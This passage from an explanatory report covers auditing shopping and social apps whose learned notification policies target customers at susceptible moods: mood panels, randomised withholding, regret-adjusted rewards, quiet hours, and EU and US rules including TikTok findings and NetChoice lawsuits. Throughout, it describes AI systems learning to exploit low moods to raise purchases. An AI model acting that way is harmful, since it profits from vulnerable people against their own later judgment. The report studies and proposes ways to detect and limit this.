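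The edit also does not show where the behaviour came from. A model might push products on unhappy customers because of feedback training, an instruction in its prompt, or sales talk in the text it first learned from. To isolate the effect of feedback training, the auditor would have to run the same test, with the same prompt, on the model before and after it. An outside auditor would need the company to provide both versions.

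## Testing and limiting what the policy does

An auditor needs access to a model to edit its activations, but can audit the system's behaviour with only a record of how people felt, which messages they received and what they did next. A behavioural audit also covers the whole system, including the stored tables and schedulers that a probe of the network would miss.

### Comparing messages with random moments

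The auditor recruits customers who agree to answer a short question on their phones about how they feel. The phone asks it whenever the app is about to send a message, and also at random times. The question has to come before the message, because a message can change someone's mood. The auditor then compares two rates:

ratio = P(susceptible | message) / P(susceptible | random time)

In the example with two sending times, the app sends messages only at 11 p.m., when 40% of customers are susceptible. When the auditor questions customers at random, half at each hour, 25% are susceptible, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.6. The auditor needs about 150 answers in each group to detect this difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

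That number applies when every answer comes from a different person. If each person gives m answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2, that means about 420 answers per group instead of 150. Asking the same people both before messages and at random times avoids much of this increase, because lasting differences between people then cancel out.

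The result depends on which random moments the auditor uses. Compared with random moments at 11 p.m., the app's messages score 40/40, or 1.0, because this comparison removes the effect of the hour. The same-hour comparison is still useful as an additional test. Suppose the app writes only to the restless customers at 11 p.m., 70% of whom are susceptible. Its ratio is 2.8 against all random moments and 1.75 against random moments at that hour, so the choice of hour accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the choice of customers for a factor of 1.75.

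### Counting where the added purchases come from

Polling scores 1.0 on this test, since messages sent at both hours reach susceptible people exactly as often as random questions do. The auditor therefore also has to measure what share of the added purchases comes from susceptible moments:

share = p uₛ / [ p uₛ + (1 − p) uₒ ]

Here p is the share of messages that reach susceptible people, uₛ is the uplift for those people, and uₒ is the uplift for everyone else. If the uplift did not depend on mood, the result would equal p.

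| Policy | Messages reaching susceptible people | Ratio to random moments | Added purchases from susceptible moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. only | 10% | 0.4 | 53% |
| Both hours (polling) | 25% | 1.0 | 77% |
| 11 p.m. only | 40% | 1.6 | 87% |
| 11 p.m., restless customers only | 70% | 2.8 | 96% |

Even the morning policy, which mostly avoids susceptible moments, gets half of its added purchases from them.

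To estimate the two uplifts, the auditor needs the app to randomly withhold each message it plans to send to a panel member, with a 50% chance. About 100 susceptible moments with a message and 100 without are enough to detect an uplift of 10 points. Detecting the 1-point uplift among ordinary customers takes about 3,820 of each. For the polling policy, 16,000 answered moments would give an estimated share of 77%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A panel of 1,000 people answering twice a day could provide that many in eight days if nobody skipped a question.

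Asking people about their mood may affect what they buy. Someone who has just reported feeling low may think twice about buying a jacket. This can happen whether or not the person receives a message, so the comparison remains fair, but the panel may respond less to messages than other customers do.

### Where the randomisation comes from

A system that explores already randomises some of its messages. If the app acts at random 10% of the time, it withholds its evening message 5% of the time. In a panel of 1,000 people, that gives 50 withheld messages a day, about 30 of them meant for customers in an ordinary state. At that rate, the auditor would need about four months to collect 3,820 cases from customers in that state, compared with 13 days if the app flipped a coin for every message.

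Some systems explore less as they learn. The marketing system that Jeunen and colleagues tested uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action from the system's current estimates and takes the action with the highest value. As those estimates become more certain, the system rarely tries hours that look poor. The auditor can still use these data if the company records the probability of each action at the time it was chosen.

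The trial's control group cannot replace randomised sends. Its members received marketing messages too, so comparing the two groups does not show the effect of sending a message. The trial also assigned people rather than moments to one system or the other.

A micro-randomised trial suits the audit because it randomises each person again at every decision point. The workplace trial by Bidargaddi and colleagues and the Drink Less trial by Bell and colleagues both used this design. An auditor would add a question about mood before each randomisation.

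The number of options also affects what an audit can detect. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, draw on push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack. They point out that if a company spreads its messages evenly over K options, a policy that always picks one option matches only about 1/K of the log. If the app randomised over ten possible sending hours, a tenth of its data would bear on sending at 11 p.m. That could be too little data to detect a real effect, so an auditor who finds none should not report that there is none.

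### Separating exploitation from convenience

Neither measure shows whether customers would endorse what they bought, so the auditor also has to check whether they later got refunds, turned off notifications or regretted the purchase.

Refund data is free to collect, but it misses purchases that can't be returned, such as meals and lost bets. Disabled notifications indicate annoyance more than regret. Asking customers directly is more informative. A susceptible purchase is by definition one that people would not endorse in their ordinary state, so the best time to ask is when they next report feeling ordinary. Someone who still feels low the next morning may regret everything, or may defend the purchase because it was the day's only pleasure.

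Suppose customers regret 10% of their ordinary purchases and half of those they make only because they are susceptible. After 1,000 evening messages, they make 66 purchases, 36 of which depend on their being susceptible. They would regret 18 of those 36 and 3 of the other 30, or 32% overall. If the evening customers just had free time and were not susceptible, they would regret about 10%. The auditor could distinguish these cases by comparing about 50 purchases made after an evening message with about 50 made on evenings when the app withheld its message. Only 2% of customers buy without a message, so the app would have to withhold about 2,500 messages to collect the second 50.

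### Audits of advertising delivery

Researchers have used audits of this kind to find patterns that no advertiser requested. For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook's system then chose which members of that audience saw each one. In the most extreme cases, 85% of the people who saw advertisements for supermarket cashiers were female, and 75% of those who saw advertisements for jobs at taxi companies were Black.

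Facebook reported the region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore used voter records to build audiences of white people from some regions and Black people from others, so that region revealed race. They also made some images almost fully transparent, so that only software could detect them. Delivery still differed by sex, which suggests that the system classified the images automatically and didn't only react to users' clicks.

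Such a pattern might arise only because the people who saw an advertisement were better qualified for the job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), using pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one, a difference that qualifications could not explain. They found no such pattern on LinkedIn. A mood audit needs a similar control, and later regret could serve as one.

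Later work shows that requiring a company to meet a numerical target can have unwanted effects. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to reduce differences between the intended and actual audiences of housing advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that Meta's new system reduced these differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

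A target for the mood ratio could go wrong in a similar way. If a regulator told the company running the shopping app to reduce the app's ratio from 1.6 to 1.0, the company could comply by adding a morning message for everyone. Added purchases at susceptible moments would then rise from 40 to 50 a day per 1,000 customers.

A mood audit is also harder than an advertising audit. Mood can change within hours, so auditors have to ask people about it repeatedly, which they rarely need to do for sex or race. The researchers could buy advertisements without Facebook's help, but an outside auditor cannot make a company hold back its messages.

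### What a panel costs and what it misses

A panel recreates the mood data the company may have deleted to comply with the rules. In the EU, answers that reveal someone's mental health count as health data, which a company usually needs explicit consent to process. An independent auditor could keep the answers away from the company, but a leak or a court order could still expose them.

An old survey technique called randomised response offers more protection. Half of the time, the phone replaces the customer's answer with a random yes or no. No single answer then proves anything about the customer, but the auditor can still estimate the overall rate:

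P(yes recorded) = 0.25 + 0.5 × P(susceptible)

If the true rates are 40% and 25%, the recorded rates are 45% and 37.5%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 670 answers per group instead of 150.

People who join such a panel may differ from those who don't. Someone who hides a gambling problem from their family is unlikely to volunteer for questions about their feelings. Paying participants helps with recruitment but may attract people who are short of money, and they could respond differently to offers.

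An average can also hide a large effect on a few customers. Suppose an app treats 98% of its customers neutrally, so that 25% of their messages arrive at susceptible moments, but reaches the other 2% at such moments 80% of the time. Overall, 26.1% of its messages reach susceptible people, which is 1.04 times the neutral rate. The auditor would need about 25,000 answers in each group to detect this, but only about ten in each if they all came from the affected customers. A panel of 1,000 would include about 20 of these customers, but the auditor wouldn't know which ones they were.

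Lee and colleagues use artificial data to demonstrate the problem. They created five types of user and five messages, each of which worked best for one type. Averaged over all users, the messages performed equally well, and a standard test found no difference between them (p = 0.75). But a policy that matched messages to users doubled the success rate. An auditor should therefore examine groups likely to be at risk, such as the heaviest spenders and people active late at night. If the auditor examines many groups, some will look suspicious by chance, so the auditor has to choose the groups in advance or confirm the results on new data.

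### Quiet hours and frequency caps

A company or regulator can limit harm without measuring anyone's mood. Quiet hours stop the system from sending messages at certain times, and a frequency cap limits how many it sends each person. The table shows what such limits would do in the shopping app, per 1,000 customers a day.

| Rule | Added purchases | Of which at susceptible moments |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, messages at both hours | 65 | 50 (77%) |
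| One message a day at an hour the app chooses | 46 | 40 (87%) |
| One message a day at a random hour | 32.5 | 25 (77%) |
| Nothing after 10 p.m., app moves to 9.30 p.m. | 41.5 | 35 (84%) |

The last row assumes that 35% of customers are susceptible at 9.30 p.m. Quiet hours do little in that case because the app moves to the nearest hour that the rule allows. They also would not help the nurse on night shifts, whose worst hour is 10 a.m., but they do let most people sleep.

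A cap works better when the system cannot choose the hour. Picking the hour at random reduces purchases at susceptible moments from 40 to 25, and the company also loses 13.5 of its 46 added purchases. Customers could instead pick the hour themselves, ideally one when their mood is ordinary.

Only the phone can limit the total number of notifications from dozens of apps, because a cap on one app does not affect the others. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested batched delivery with 237 people over two weeks. Participants who received their notifications in three daily batches reported feeling more attentive, more productive and in a better mood than those who received them as usual. Those who received none reported more anxiety and a greater fear of missing out. The trial measured well-being but not purchases, so it supports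 batching but does not show that batching reduces exploitation.

### Rewards that count regret

A company could also change what its system learns from. The simplest version stops counting purchases that customers regret:

r = purchases − regretted purchases

With the regret rates from the earlier example, 1,000 evening messages add 46 purchases, 19 of which customers regret. Subtracting those lowers the uplift from 4.6 points to 2.7, below the app's threshold of 3, so the app stops sending the messages. On the payday morning, 1,000 messages also add 46 purchases, but customers regret only about 7. The adjusted uplift is 3.9 points, so the app keeps sending them. The new reward distinguishes two moments that the old one treated as identical, without any data on mood.

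Customers lose something too, because the 27 evening purchases they would not have regretted also disappear. Long-term rewards can lead a network to form a mood variable, and this one may do so. A leakage audit could then count against a company that had made its system safer.

The adjustment works only if customers report their regrets. If the company treats silence as satisfaction, the evening uplift would fall below 3 points only if customers reported at least 84% of their regretted purchases. The company could extrapolate from the answers it receives, but that would understate regret if people who feel ashamed answer less often.

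The timing of the question also matters. A system that waits a month for each customer's answer learns slowly, so engineers will prefer a signal that arrives the next day, but a fast signal can mislead. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, the fast signal had a correlation of 0.77 with the true outcome across individual users, yet ranking the messages by that signal exactly reversed their true order. A policy trained on it did 50% worse than choosing at random. Before a company trains on next-day regret, it should check that the hours with the least next-day regret also have the least regret a month later.

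### Emotion and manipulation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. It bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) treat how a person types as biometric data, but not what they write. An app that inferred stress from typing rhythm would fall under the definition. A chat assistant that inferred it from the words "awful day" would not, and neither would the shopping app, even if it still had its diary column. A company can therefore use a labelled mood variable without falling under the definition.

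Two other bans in the Act are more relevant to the shopping app. Like the ban on emotion recognition, they have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, whether that is the system's objective or only its effect. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it, so a company could not defend itself simply by showing that nobody planned them.

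The requirement of significant harm is a larger obstacle. Regret over buying a jacket would not meet it, though gambling losses as large as RTM's might. A truthful offer at 11 p.m. may also not count as a manipulative technique.

The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". This list does not include passing moods. The guidelines specifically exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, whatever their social or economic position. Under the same guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still breach the ban on manipulation, so a system that learned to write to lonely people would break the law only if it met that ban's stricter test.

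### Night-time notifications to minors in the United States

Section 1502 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Overnight notifications*, prohibits an "addictive social media platform" from sending minors notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Eastern time without verifiable parental consent. The section takes effect on 25 January 2027. The law covers services that offer such a feed as a significant part of what they do, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

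To enforce this rule, an investigator needs to know when a notification went out, what it concerned, how old the recipient was and whether a parent had consented. Nobody has to prove what the system represents or what the company intended. But the rule does not cover adults or ordinary shopping messages, and a platform could still send a notification to a 15-year-old at 11.55 p.m.

The rule may not survive in court. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued on 23 November 2026 to block the law's rules on feeds and overnight notifications. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults, who would have to prove their age. The state's rules require platforms to offer an age check that doesn't need a government ID, and they restrict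 what companies may do with the information. As with a mood panel, though, a company still has to collect personal data to identify the people it must protect.

NetChoice has already won against a similar rule in California's SB 976. California Insider's *Federal Court Partially Blocks California Law Tackling Minors’ Social Media Addiction* reports that the rule restricted notifications to minors at night and during school hours. Judge Edward Davila blocked it on 31 December 2024 because he found NetChoice's free-speech challenge likely to succeed, according to the Daily Journal's *US judge partially blocks California law restricting social media notifications to minors*. The Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification* reports that he objected in part because other apps, such as ESPN's, could still send notifications at those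 times.

New York's rule has the same gap. It covers only notifications that certain platforms send about their feeds, so other apps could still message a teenager overnight.

EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the part of SB 976 that restricts addictive feeds. Some other parts of the law remain blocked, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*. These probably include the limits on notification hours, because NetChoice had already won on that point and had no reason to appeal it.

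### The European Commission and TikTok's design

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their own design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Neither duty depends on whether a system detects emotion.

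The European Commission has applied these articles to TikTok twice in 2026. In February, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A platform can measure such behaviour without a probe or a questionnaire. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and suggested effective breaks, including at night.

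*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published by the European Commission in November, addresses the recommender itself. The more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed shows, and the Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. A feed trained on viewing time could produce this pattern without a mood variable. If people who feel low watch sad videos for longer, the feed will show them more of them.

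Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists changes the Commission suggested, such as relying more on users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. Both would change what the system learns from, as a regret term would. Dropping viewing time might achieve less than the Commission hopes, because likes, comments and repeat views can also reflect how someone feels. TikTok could test whether people who report feeling low still get sad videos more often than other users after the change.

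All of these findings are preliminary. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Precise rules and broad ones

The table compares these rules by what an investigator would have to establish.

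| Rule | What an investigator must show | Can it apply without a mood variable? | Covers adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion recognition | The system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | No | Yes |
| AI Act, manipulation | A manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation, with likely significant harm | Yes, but passing moods are not listed | Yes |
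| New York, overnight notifications | A feed notification to a minor at night without parental consent | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act | A very large platform failed to assess or reduce a risk from its design | Yes | Yes |

New York's rule is the easiest to check and the easiest to avoid. The broader rules could in principle cover the shopping app's conduct, but companies can dispute what they mean. In the United States, vagueness alone may be enough to invalidate a broad rule. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court found another California law's ban on "dark patterns" likely to be unconstitutionally vague. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

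A ban on exploiting low moods could face the same objection. Legislators could make it more precise by requiring large companies to hold back a small random share of their messages, survey customers about their purchases and report how many regretted purchases the messages add. Companies would then know what to measure, and regulators could judge the results without deciding whether a system represents mood. But regulators would still have to decide how much regret is too much, and a limit based on a company's average could miss harm to the 2% of customers the company treats worst.
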